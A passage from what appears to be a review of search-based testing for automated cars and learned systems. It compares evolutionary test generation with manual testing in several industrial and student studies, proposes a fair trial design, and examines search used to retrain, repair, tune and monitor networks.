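| µMOEA | 3,756 | 313 | 12 | 10 |
| µMOEA with a random first generation | 3,922 | 308 | 12.7 | 10 |
| µMOEA without new scenes from GPT-4 during the search | 3,352 | 138 | 24.3 | 6 |
| MOSAT | 3,541 | 57 | 62 | 6 |

When GPT-4 wrote the first generation, µMOEA found its first violation after 11 minutes instead of 39, but the totals after 24 hours were almost the same. The scenes GPT-4 wrote later mattered much more. Without them, µMOEA found fewer than half as many violations and missed four types. That version still found 2.4 times as many violations as MOSAT, so the adaptive rules probably help too, although GPT-4 wrote its first generation.

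The experiment does not show that the new scenes had to come from a language model. Any stuck search may benefit from new scenes, and Tian and colleagues did not try inserting random ones at the same points. In the parking experiments, the diversified version of NSGA-II covered more failures partly by inserting random tests. The results also come from one driving system on one road, and the researchers themselves sorted the violations into types.

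Language models also produce many unusable tests. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write scenarios for tool-using agents from 258 outlines. GPT-5.4's output for 80 of them was not in the required format, and an automated critic rejected 78 of the remaining 178, which left 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever made format errors. An agent running on GPT-5.4 did worse on the scenarios GPT-5.4 had written, completing 31% of them and 39% of Gemini's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people had checked only Gemini's scenarios, and some of GPT-5.4's may have been impossible to complete.

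## Comparisons with manual testing and reports from industry

A search tool is useful to a car maker only if it finds failures that the company's own testers would miss, or takes less work to find the ones they would catch.

### How companies test automated cars

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. Their test scenarios come from standards and regulations, experts, recordings of real drives and scenario generators. Their teams also replay the recordings or alter them to make new tests.

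Nearly all the interviewees described several stages of testing. Simulation suits large numbers of tests and dangerous scenes. Later stages add the real software, the electronics and the vehicle, first on a proving ground and then on public roads, because a simulator does not reproduce every delay or sensor effect. One tester described critical failures that appear only occasionally on the vehicle and that nobody can reproduce, so flaky results also occur outside simulators.

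Companies decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, coverage, mileage targets and certification tests. Two interviewees said they also rely on experience when the numbers are inconclusive, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test. None described an established way to tell whether a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough.

Search is one of several ways to generate scenarios. One interviewee, an engineering manager, complained that critical scenarios from optimisation or AI can be unrealistic or unlike actual driving. Seven of the nine interviewees were contacts of the research team or its earlier industry partners, and the researchers did not observe any testing. The interviews therefore show that these practices exist, but not how common they are.

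### What keeps search tools out

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established car company. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated the questions from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, each averaging 4.4, were how testing should change when a single network, rather than a chain of modules, drives the car, and how to argue that testing of such a car is complete. The credibility of simulators came next, at 4.2.

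The researchers then searched for papers on the top two questions and selected 17 from 1,389. Sixteen of the 17 propose ways to generate critical scenarios. Only one deals with whether testing is complete, which finding more failing scenarios does not show.

All 21 practitioners heard summaries of the papers and commented on them but did not try the tools. They rated most of the methods relevant. They liked EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that temporarily freezes the less important properties of a scene, because their own database of scenarios keeps growing. They also liked CCTest, which uses braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest scenes in which a car should still be able to avoid a collision.

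One paper combines subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, with a method that draws increasingly dangerous scenes. Practitioners at the company said they already use some similar guided sampling, but that it struggles when a scene has many variables.

The practitioners saw a more basic obstacle to using AutoFuzz, an evolutionary tool for finding traffic violations. A search has to change scenarios freely and run many altered versions, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely change, and its systems cannot yet run large numbers of altered scenes. The practitioners also expected trouble fitting other methods into their existing software because those methods combine so many models and tools.

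Good experimental results did not always persuade people at the company. They found the scenarios from MORLOT, Ul Haq's reinforcement-learning method, hard to interpret and thought that a search aimed only at breaking requirements could produce unrealistic scenarios. They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. These opinions come from a single company, but the objection about realism matches the engineering manager's complaint in the interviews.

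### A search against Delphi's own tests

In *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) directly compared their search with engineers' tests. They worked with Delphi, a car-parts supplier, on software that controls the air pressure from an engine's supercharger by moving a flap between 0 (open) and 1 (closed). Engineers had designed the controller by conventional control methods, without machine learning. Each simulation took 31 seconds, so the researchers used hill climbing instead of evolving a whole population.

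A test consists of two numbers: the position where the flap starts and the position it must then move to. The flap has to reach its target, stay there, respond quickly and not swing far past the target. Matinnejad and colleagues turned these requirements into five scores. For smoothness, let t_c be the first moment at which the flap comes within 0.05 of its target. The score is

smoothness = max |target − actual position|, taken over all times after t_c.

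If the flap moves from 0.8 towards a target of 0.3 but dips to 0.1 first, the score is the overshoot, 0.2. Another score is used to find small moves that cause large overshoots. It divides the overshoot by the sum of the overshoot and the length of the move. An overshoot of 0.1 therefore scores 0.5 after a move of 0.1 and 0.1 after a move of 0.9.

The researchers divided the square of possible tests into 100 regions and ran random tests until each region had at least ten. They coloured the regions by average score to make a map. Delphi's expert chose the three worst critical regions for each score. Delphi's experts pay most attention to moves that start or end with the flap nearly closed, because damage is more likely in those moves. In each chosen region, the search started from the worst random test and took 100 steps.

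The search produced 15 worst-case scenarios. Delphi's engineers judged six of them acceptable and nine to be violations of the requirements. The engineers had found none of the nine in their own manual tests of the model. The largest undershoot was about 0.05 in the manual tests and about 0.2 in the search. The longest response time was about 50 milliseconds in the manual tests and 150 in the search.

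The engineers then repeated the scenarios on a test rig with real hardware and a more realistic model of the rest of the system. The three slow responses disappeared, so the original model of the flap had been too imprecise. The other six violations recurred, but the engineers found no defect in the controller to explain them. They suspected the cause was settings that would have different values in a real car. None of the nine violations led to a confirmed fault in the controller, though three exposed the error in the flap model, which was also useful to find.

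Matinnejad and colleagues did not give manual testing and the search equal effort. They describe manual testing at this stage as a small number of simulations that engineers choose from experience and inspect one by one. The search needed about 1,500 random tests for the map and another 1,500 for the hill climbing, which is about 26 hours of computing if one set of random tests was used for all five scores. They do not report how long the engineers spent on their tests.

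The number of tests may explain most of the result. In one smoothness region, hill climbing raised the worst score by only 7.8% over the random tests. If it raised the undershoot by the same proportion to reach 0.2, random testing alone had reached about 0.19, nearly four times the engineers' maximum. The experts also helped to choose where to search. The experiment is good evidence that engineers can find worse cases with an automated tool than without one, but weak evidence for guided search in particular.

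### Where manual tests did better

Enoiu and colleagues compared manual testing with CompleteTest, a testing tool for the industrial controllers that run trains and power plants. CompleteTest finds inputs that make every decision in the code come out both true and false. It does this with a model checker, a program that systematically explores a system's possible states, rather than with an evolutionary search.

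*A Controlled Experiment in Testing of Safety-Critical Embedded Software* reports how 23 master's students tested two industrial programs, one that calculates a shutdown signal for a nuclear reactor and one that controls fans on a train. The students first wrote tests from the specification. A week later, they created tests to cover the code, both by hand and with CompleteTest. The researchers inserted small errors, called seeded faults, into the programs and measured how many each set of tests detected. The table shows the averages.

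| Program | Tests | Seeded faults detected | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | By hand, from the specification | 93.9% | 58 |
| Reactor shutdown | By hand, to cover the code | 72.3% | 30 |
| Reactor shutdown | CompleteTest | 72.5% | 4 |
| Fan control | By hand, from the specification | 98.6% | 32 |
| Fan control | By hand, to cover the code | 88.8% | 26 |
| Fan control | CompleteTest | 90.8% | 4 |

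Tests written from the specification were significantly better on both programs. However, students who aimed for coverage did no better than the tool, so the difference seems to come from the goal of the tests rather than who wrote them. Suppose a program should react when x is at least 10, and someone changes "at least" to "more than". Tests with x = 5 and x = 15 cover both outcomes of the decision but miss the fault, which only x = 10 reveals. A person who reads the number 10 in the specification is likely to try it.

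CompleteTest also had far less time, and the experiment does not show what it could have found in an hour. The number of tests does not fully explain the students' results, because random test sets as large as their specification-based sets detected fewer faults on both programs. On the reactor program, however, the random sets detected more faults than CompleteTest.

The gap was smaller when the testers were professionals. In *An Industrial Study on Automated Test Generation and Manual Testing*, Enoiu and colleagues used 61 programs from a Bombardier Transportation train control system to compare tests written by the company's engineers with tests generated by CompleteTest. The engineers' tests detected 86.3% of the seeded faults on average and CompleteTest's detected 82.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). For some types of fault, such as a swapped timer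 or an added negation, the engineers' tests detected about 13% more.

Manual testing took an estimated 165 minutes per program, compared with 20 for CompleteTest. Three engineers supplied the estimates of human time, so the saving is approximate. People spent nearly all of CompleteTest's 20 minutes checking results, because the tool supplies inputs but not the correct outputs. CompleteTest produced fewer tests per program (about 7 instead of 13), but enlarging its test sets to the size of the engineers' did not make them better than the manual ones.

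EvoSuite uses a genetic algorithm to generate tests for Java programs. Enoiu and colleagues summarise an experiment and a replication by Fraser and colleagues, with 97 participants in total. EvoSuite achieved high code coverage, but participants did not find measurably more faults with it than with manual testing. In another study that Enoiu and colleagues cite, generated tests covered more code than the developers' own tests and detected 40% of 357 real faults from open-source projects.

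These results are a reason not to count coverage as success, but they do not transfer directly to tests of automated cars. CompleteTest and EvoSuite generate tests to cover code, while a search on a car is usually meant to cause a collision or other violation. Also, the students' advantage came from a detailed specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

### Comparisons on learned systems

*Text2Scenario* (2025) compares four human experts with several language-model set-ups at turning written descriptions into simulator scenario files for testing automated cars. The researchers recorded errors in the files and the time taken, and 15 students watched videos of the scenarios and scored how well each matched its description. These results show how well and how fast the experts and models can write down a given scenario, but not which of them would think of scenarios in which the car fails.

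Langford, Ul Haq, and Sorokin and colleagues compared their searches on learned systems with other algorithms, not with human testers. The engineers at IEE said the dangerous region on bends matched their intuition, but they saw that region only after the search had found it. People often find a result obvious once they know it, so their comment does not show that they would have tested those bends themselves.

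The Delphi result may underestimate or overestimate what a search could add on a learned system. An engineer who understands a flap can reason about where it will overshoot, but cannot work out from a network's weights which raindrop will make the network miss a pedestrian, and this favours the search. But Delphi's tests had only two inputs and were almost all meaningful, while a driving scene has dozens of properties, and many combinations of them are impossible or irrelevant. Testers who know how people drive can avoid those combinations more easily than an algorithm can.

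### Combining engineers' knowledge with search

Engineers can also put what they know into the search. ATheNA, for example, adds a hand-written score to one derived automatically from a formal requirement. Formica and colleagues tested it on seven models from a competition for testing tools, with 39 combinations of a requirement and permitted inputs. They compared it with S-Taliro, which uses only the automatic score, and with a version of ATheNA that uses only the hand-written one.

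ATheNA was tested with two ways of merging the scores. One did better than the baselines on about 74% of the combinations, and the other on all of them. ATheNA found 7.9% and 11.9% more failing tests than S-Taliro, and 8.1% and 12.1% more than the version with only hand-written scores. The two kinds of score were therefore about equally good on their own, and the benefit came from using them together. ATheNA also found a failing test in each of two larger models, an electric car's control software and a medical ventilator.

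An increase of about a tenth is worth having if an engineer can write the score in a few minutes, but perhaps not if it takes days. The comparison is also between fitness functions, so it does not show whether the engineer would have found more failures by spending the same time writing tests.

Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) review this work in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* and describe a second tool, Hecate, which gets its input space, fitness function and oracle from tests that engineers have already written. Suppose an existing test of a cruise control raises the set speed from 50 to 80 km/h after ten seconds and checks that the car reaches the new speed within a minute. The engineer replaces the 80 km/h and the ten seconds with ranges, and Hecate searches them for values that make the check fail.

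This removes much of the preparation that a search normally needs and suits companies that already have many tests. It also keeps the search close to situations that an engineer once thought worth testing, but this makes Hecate unlikely to find a failure in a situation that no existing test resembles. On one car model, Hecate found far fewer failing tests than on the others, which Formica, Lawford and Menghi attribute to the system and the engineers' input rather than to the tool.

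Hecate helped engineers find faults while they developed a cruise control for an industrial simulator, through seven main versions and 21 minor ones. A later version of the tool reads requirements from tables and found failing tests for 85% of its benchmarks, including three versions of the cruise control in which the earlier tool had found nothing. Most of this evidence comes from conventional control models and has limited relevance to networks that process camera images.

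Formica, Lawford and Menghi also argue that researchers should study fewer systems in more depth, and they endorse an earlier claim that "generalizability is overrated". Developing and testing the cruise control took eight months, so a study of many such systems could take years. The Delphi experiment supports part of their argument, since only the engineers' follow-up revealed that three of the violations came from an imprecise model. But one detailed case cannot show how often a search finds something that testers miss, which a company also needs to know when choosing between a search tool and another tester.

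### A fair trial

A fair trial would put people and search to work on the same version of the same system. For an automated car, the organisers could recruit several teams and assign each one at random to a way of working:

- Testers use their normal methods, including recorded drives, crash reports and scenarios that they write themselves.
- Engineers set up and run a guided search.
- Engineers do the same preparation but draw the tests at random.
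- Testers use their normal methods and the search together.

The random group is necessary because, at Delphi, running and scoring thousands of tests may have mattered more than using search to guide them. The combined group is closest to how a company would use the tool.

Every team would get the same working hours and simulator time, for example 40 hours of work and 200 hours of simulation. The working hours must include choosing the variables, writing the fitness function and sorting through the results. At 1.2 minutes per test, 200 hours are enough for 10,000 simulations. Testers who design each scene by hand will not run that many, so the organisers should report how much working and simulator time each team used. They should also repeat the trial on the next version of the software, because a search that took 30 hours to set up may then need only two, and testers can reuse their old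 scenarios.

Judges would then assess the reported failures without knowing which team found them. They could guess that an algorithm chose a speed of 13.8472 m/s, so the organisers should round such values, rerun the tests to check that they still fail, and show the judges only a video and a standard description. The judges would accept a failure if the scene could occur in the car's intended use and a careful driver could have avoided the accident. The organisers should also run each accepted scene several times, and repeat a sample in a more detailed simulator or on a test track.

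The final score should count distinct causes, because a search can report the same weakness hundreds of times. The clearest rule is that two failures have the same cause if one repair removes both. If repairs would take too long, developers can group failures by a rule that the organisers fix in advance.

The choice of what to count can reverse the result. In an invented example, a search reports 200 collisions. The judges accept 120 of them, which have 8 distinct causes. The testers report 25 collisions, and the judges accept 22, which have 11 distinct causes. The search produces more reports and more valid failures, but finds fewer causes. If five causes appear in both lists, the search found three that the testers missed, and the testers found six that the search missed. A company that already employs the testers would care most about the three causes that only the search found.

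Such a trial needs many teams, because testers differ in skill and one very strong team could decide a small comparison. With three teams in each of two groups, the usual rank test gives a p-value of 0.1 even if every team in one group beats every team in the other. If a randomly chosen search team would beat a randomly chosen team of testers 75% of the time, the trial would need about 21 teams per group, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 working hours per team, the trial would take 1,680 hours.

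The organisers would need fewer teams if every team used both methods, as Enoiu's students did, because each team would be compared with itself. But a team that has already seen the car fail on wet bends will look there again when it switches methods. The organisers would therefore need two systems of similar difficulty, and half the teams would start with each method.

The organisers could seed weaknesses to learn what every team missed. For example, they might retrain a pedestrian detector without any images of people with umbrellas, confirm that it now fails on them, and see which teams find the failure. Real weaknesses should count too, since people may be especially good at guessing what an organiser would leave out.

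The same design works for a language-model assistant, with a red team (people who deliberately try to provoke bad answers) as the manual group. Human judges, not a language model, should assess both groups' results.

A company could start with a smaller test on its own records, running a search on a version of its software from before manual testing began and comparing the results with the faults the testers later found and the hours they logged. The engineers who set up the search must not know those faults, or they could write the fitness function to find them.

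## Search used to retrain, repair and tune systems

Suppose a search has shown that a car's detector misses pedestrians behind a large raindrop in the middle of the lens. The engineers can add images with such drops to the training data and retrain the network. They can change a few of the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, without retraining it. They can change settings elsewhere in the car, such as its top speed in rain. Or they can leave the detector as it is and have the car drive more cautiously when it recognises such a drop. Researchers have used search for all four approaches.

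### Retraining on the contexts a search found

Langford retrained his two image networks with the contexts in Enki's archive. In each pass through the training data, the procedure left about half the images unchanged and applied a randomly chosen context to each of the others. Over many passes, each network trained on every image both clean and under several different conditions. The clean images matter because retraining on corrupted images alone may significantly lower a network's accuracy on clean ones, according to *DeepPatch*, a paper on repair without the original training data.

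Langford measured robustness by how much the contexts disturb the network's output. Let P(x) be the probabilities that the network gives to the classes for an image x, and T(g, x) the same image under context g. Then

robustness(x) = 1 / max D(P(x), P(T(g, x))), with the maximum over all contexts g in the test.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a two-class network is 90% sure of "deer" on the clean image and 60% sure under the worst raindrop, D is about 0.23 and the robustness for that image is about 4.4. A network's overall robustness is the average over all test images.

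The table shows how much more robust the networks retrained with Enki's contexts were than the original networks and networks retrained on randomly drawn contexts.

| Condition | CIFAR-10, gain over original | CIFAR-10, gain over random | KITTI, gain over original | KITTI, gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
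| All combined | 2.67 | 0.45 | 5.76 | 1.51 |

Random contexts alone account for 66% to 83% of the gain over the original network on CIFAR-10 and, except with raindrops, for half to three quarters of it on KITTI. A team without a search tool could therefore get most of the gain by adding random raindrops and darkness to its training images.

The KITTI raindrop result is the only one in which the gain over random retraining is larger than the gain over no retraining. If the figures are correct, retraining with random raindrops made the network less robust. But Langford writes that the original network was the least robust, so the two figures may be swapped. They also seem to come from very few trials. He states that he ran at least ten trials of each method, but his t-tests imply fewer. The number of trials in a t-test can be calculated from its reported values as (t × standard deviation /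 mean)². For the KITTI raindrop, this gives (7.02 × 0.24 / 1.19)², or two trials. The same calculation gives two to five trials for the other KITTI comparisons and five to seven for those on CIFAR-10.

The robustness measure has its own weaknesses. It doesn't depend on whether the output is correct, so a network that labels a deer as a horse both with and without the raindrop counts as perfectly robust. Images that the contexts hardly affect also dominate the average. If the largest divergences for two images are 0.1 and 2, their robustness values are 10 and 0.5. Halving the first divergence raises the average by 5, while halving the second, where the network needs more improvement, raises it by only 0.25. After either kind of retraining, both networks also classified or detected more objects correctly in the altered test images, which is better evidence that retraining helped.

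### Repairing a few weights

Retraining changes all of a network's weights, so the network may give wrong answers where it was right before. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) proposed changing only a few weights, as a stopgap until a team can retrain the network properly.

Arachne first looks for weights to change among those that feed the network's last layer (about 41,000 in the CIFAR-10 network). For each weight, it computes how strongly the error on the misclassified images depends on the weight and how much the weight contributes to the output. With five misclassified images, it keeps the 100 weights that score highest on the first measure, then narrows these to the Pareto front of the two measures, which contains about five weights on average.

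Particle swarm optimisation then looks for new values for these weights. Each of 100 particles is a list of values. At every step, it moves partly towards the best list it has found so far and partly towards the best list that any particle has found. The fitness function, which the search maximises, is

fitness = (repaired + 1)/(loss on failing images + 1) + (intact + 1)/(loss on correct images + 1)

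Here "repaired" counts the previously misclassified images that the network now gets right, and "intact" counts how many of 200 previously correct images it still gets right. The loss measures the size of the error, so the score improves when the error shrinks, even if the answer is still wrong.

With these numbers, the second term is much larger than the first. Suppose a patch repairs a single failing image and lowers its loss from 3 to 0.5. The first term rises from 0.25 to 1.33. If the loss on the 200 correct images rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the second term falls from 182.7 to 181.1 even though all 200 remain correct, so the unrepaired network scores higher. This weighting protects correct behaviour, but it may also explain why many repair attempts failed.

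Sohn and colleagues deliberately undertrained three networks so that they would make many mistakes. In each of 30 runs per network, Arachne tried to correct one misclassified training image. It succeeded in 20% of runs on clothing images, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10, and broke none of the 200 correctly classified images in those runs. The search never repaired anything when the researchers picked last-layer weights at random instead of using Arachne's selection.

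They then gave Arachne five examples of the CIFAR-10 network's most common mistake, which was classifying cats as dogs. After the repair, this error became 27.5% less common in the training images and 21.3% less common in the test images. However, the network now misclassified some dogs it had previously got right, and its overall test accuracy stayed at about 70%. The patch had mostly moved the border between the two classes. This is worth doing when one of the two mistakes is more serious, as when a car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

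Whether Arachne did better than retraining depends on the measure. Sohn and colleagues retrained the networks on the same few images that Arachne used. For the second most common CIFAR-10 mistake, retraining repaired 75% of the failing images and Arachne 44%. But they count a run as successful only if it repairs at least one image and breaks none of the 200 that were classified correctly. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and retraining in 20%, because retraining broke about two of the 200 on average. Retraining still raised overall accuracy slightly. Using only 205 images also made the retraining weak, so the experiment does not show how Arachne compares with adding failures to the full training set and retraining on that.

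The published version, *Arachne* (2023), replaces the particle swarm with differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. On average, its patches also corrected 61.3% of similar failures that the search had not used, compared with 10.2% for another repair technique. The tool also reduced bias in a gender classifier and worked on a network that classifies the sentiment of text. *NeuRecover* (2022) uses the network's training history to limit the damage that such repairs can do.

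### Tuning settings

Langford used evolutionary search to tune the throttle controller of EvoRally, a 1:5-scale autonomous car, in simulation. If e is the difference between the target speed and the actual speed, the controller sets

throttle = K_P · e + K_I · (accumulated e) + K_D · (rate of change of e)

and a fourth setting limits the accumulated term. The default settings had K_I = 0, which causes a steady shortfall. If holding 5 m/s takes a throttle of 0.1, a controller with K_P = 0.2 settles at 4.5 m/s, because it opens the throttle only while the car is too slow.

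Langford evolved new controller settings on a single speed signal, a 60-second sequence of target speeds. The new settings cut the mean squared error on that signal by 97%, from 0.528 to 0.018. He then tested the default and evolved settings on 2,489 other signals, which Enki had generated to produce varied errors in the default controller. On these, the evolved settings cut the average error by only 16%, from 2.672 to 2.250. When he evolved the settings again with five of Enki's most unusual signals added, the average error fell to 2.148, 20% below the default.

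Tuning may be unable to remove some of the remaining error, because the car had no brakes and could not slow down as fast as some signals required. The comparison is only with the default settings, and an engineer who noticed the steady shortfall could have raised K_I by hand. Langford presents the experiment as a proof of concept that needs repeated trials. The controller has no learned component, so the result is more informative about search than about learning-enabled systems.

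A search can also change the rules that determine which driver-assistance feature controls the brakes when several issue conflicting commands. ARIEL, a tool described by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues in 2020, repairs such rules by changing the thresholds in their conditions and the order in which they apply. A rule might give pedestrian protection control of the brakes when someone is within 10 metres, and the search might raise that threshold to 18. On two industrial driving systems, ARIEL resolved the known conflicts in less than 16 hours. Such a repair does not change the learned components. It can also cause new problems in situations the tests don't cover. With the threshold at 18 metres, the car may brake for people who are only walking along the pavement.

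When a model makes decisions about people, engineers can search for training settings that make it fairer. Suppose a bank measures fairness by the gap between the approval rates of two groups of applicants. One configuration has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 12 percentage points, another has 83% and 4 points, and a third has 80% and 5 points. The second is better than the third on both measures, so a Pareto search would keep the first two and let the bank choose between them. With 200 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, random variation typically shifts the measured gap by about 5 points. The best of several hundred configurations may therefore have a small measured gap only by chance, so the bank should measure it again on new applicants.

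Search can tune prompts in the same way. Sartaj and Ali describe Stable Yolo, which uses a multi-objective search to adjust the prompts and parameters of an image generator so that its pictures look more realistic. GreenStableYolo is also meant to make generation efficient. Sartaj and Ali point out that searches over prompts and examples need large, reliable datasets, which are often lacking. With only 20 sample requests, for example, a search could find a prompt that works well on those 20 but poorly on most others.

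An evolutionary search can even fine-tune a language model's weights. It makes several copies of the model with small random changes, scores their answers and moves the weights towards those of the better copies. The search needs only the scores, so it can use a judge that returns nothing else. But it also adapts the model to the judge's mistakes, such as the bias against slang in the earlier example. To show that either kind of tuning improved the model's behaviour, a team has to test the model on new requests, preferably with a different judge.

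### Predicting failure at run time

Engineers cannot remove every weakness from an object detector before a car goes on the road, so Enlil, another tool from Langford's thesis, trains a second network to predict when the detector will perform badly. The user describes a condition by its parameters (for rain, the angle, density and intensity) and defines categories of behaviour, for example by the share of objects that the detector finds. Enlil searches for contexts that lead to each category and trains the predictor on images altered to show them. On the road, the predictor estimates from the camera image how well the detector will perform.

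A search can help here because failures may be rare among random contexts. If the detector fails in 2% of contexts, 500 random ones include only about ten failures, and a predictor that never predicts failure is right 98% of the time. Langford tested Enlil on two sets of street scenes with poor lighting, rain and fog. He reports that its predictors were at least as accurate as those trained on random contexts, with fewer training examples. He attributes this to the more even mix of behaviours in Enlil's training data.

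However, testing a predictor on equal numbers of failures and harmless situations can make it look better than it will be on the road. Suppose it detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless situations. In such a test, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of driving situations are failures, about 8% of its alarms are correct, and a car that slowed down at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

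In *EvoEye*, Mingfei Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a collision predictor that reads the messages passed between the modules of Baidu Apollo and estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds. They first trained it on six hours of random simulated scenes, then spent another six hours collecting more scenes in three ways: random search, a genetic algorithm that looks for collisions, and their own search for scenes where the predictor's average error is large. Their method retrains the predictor and recalculates its errors after every 20 new scenes, so the search targets the predictor's current weaknesses. They drew the test scenes at random instead of using a balanced set.

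The table gives the F1 score for single frames, with the alarm threshold set to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe frames. The last two columns cover only drives in which the first predictor had missed dangerous frames. The first predictor scores zero there because the researchers chose the dangerous frames that it had missed.

| Additional scenes | Motorway | Junction | Motorway, missed frames | Junction, missed frames |
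|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.678 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.300 | 0.693 | 0.117 | 0.427 |
| Search for collisions | 0.284 | 0.681 | 0.108 | 0.372 |
| Search for prediction errors | 0.344 | 0.715 | 0.222 | 0.484 |

At this threshold, the search for collisions produced less useful training data than random search. One likely reason is that it kept finding crashes of a kind the predictor already recognised. A search that is good at finding a car's failures is therefore not necessarily good at finding training data, so the fitness function has to match the purpose. The test scenes were random, which may have favoured the random data, but the search for prediction errors still did better than random search.

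The differences are small given that the experiment had only three repetitions and two types of scene. With a stricter threshold, additional random scenes lowered the motorway score from 0.291 to 0.208, which suggests the results vary a good deal. Even the best motorway predictor raised about three false alarms for every correct one, because only 4% of frames came shortly before a collision.

### Switching behaviour

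MoDALAS, also from Langford's thesis, connects the predictor to a goal model so that the system can act on its predictions. The goal model breaks a main goal into smaller ones that the system can check while it runs. A rover's main goal might be to cross a site without hitting anyone, and its smaller goals to detect people, keep its distance and stay below a certain speed. If the predictor's output shows that the detector is unreliable in the current dust or rain, the goal of detecting people fails. The rover then switches to another way of meeting the main goal, such as driving slowly and relying on a different sensor.

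A strict model could switch modes for trivial reasons. If the rover must keep two metres away from people, 1.99 metres counts as a failure. Langford therefore lets engineers relax some goals so that they can be partly satisfied. At 1.9 metres, the rover might satisfy the distance goal to a degree of 0.95 and carry on. Goals that protect people directly should probably stay strict.

Langford demonstrated the method on a small rover with a camera and an ultrasonic range finder. He evaluated example situations with both the strict and the relaxed goal model to show which goals hold and when the rover should adapt. Testing whether the switching makes the rover safer would require comparing its collisions, and the time it loses to false alarms, with those of the same rover without MoDALAS. The thesis also proposes Anunnaki, a framework that offers failure predictors and retrained networks as services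 to a running system, so that the two can work together.

Fixed modes are easier to certify than free adaptation because engineers can examine each mode in advance. Betty Cheng and McKinley (2020), in *X-PLORE*, recommend them for this reason in systems that need certification. They also note that a system can meet all the smaller goals in its goal model and still fail the main one if the engineers left something out. For example, a car that detects an obstacle and applies the brakes may still not stop on ice. Their tool Lykus looks for such gaps while the system runs, and it found some in an industrial partner's model of adaptive cruise control.

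A search can find these gaps before the system runs, but it may need examples from another method. In experiments, evolutionary search alone found no gaps in the time allowed, because the cases that exposed them were too rare to guide it. When symbolic analysis, which treats the requirements as formulas, occasionally supplied examples of such cases, the search found a varied set of further examples. Engineers could then use these examples to correct the requirements.

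### Overfitting to the failures found

A repair overfits if it removes the failures that the engineers worked on but not others with the same cause. EvoRally's controller clearly overfit, because it improved far more on the signal used for tuning than on the others. A network retrained on 50 raindrops may likewise learn to cope with only those 50. Langford suggests varying the contexts slightly during retraining to reduce this risk. He did not do so because he wanted to compare the exact contexts that each method chose.

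The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses examples that were not used in the repair. Most of these studies include one, but they differ in what they held out.

| Study | New in the final test | Same as in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Langford, retrained networks | Test images, plus contexts from other methods | Simulated drops, brightness and contrast |
| Langford, EvoRally | Nearly all of the 2,489 speed signals | Simulated car |
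| Sohn and colleagues | Test images | Image collections |
| Mingfei Cheng and colleagues | 75 motorway and 132 junction scenes | Types of scene and simulator |

None of these tests used real traffic or real raindrops on a moving car. A network could learn to ignore the perfectly round, motionless drops in Langford's images and still fail when water runs down the lens.

Retesting the old failures also exaggerates the benefit of retraining, even if the engineers never trained on them. Suppose two networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, are each wrong on 10% of images but share only half of their errors. The second network gets half of the first one's failures right, although it is no better overall. A fair control is therefore a network retrained on the original data alone and tested on the same failures.

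Engineers can avoid this problem by running a new search on the repaired system with the same budget as before. If the new search finds 80 other failures, the system is only slightly harder to break than before, even if it now passes 90 of the 100 tests that exposed distinct failures in the first search.
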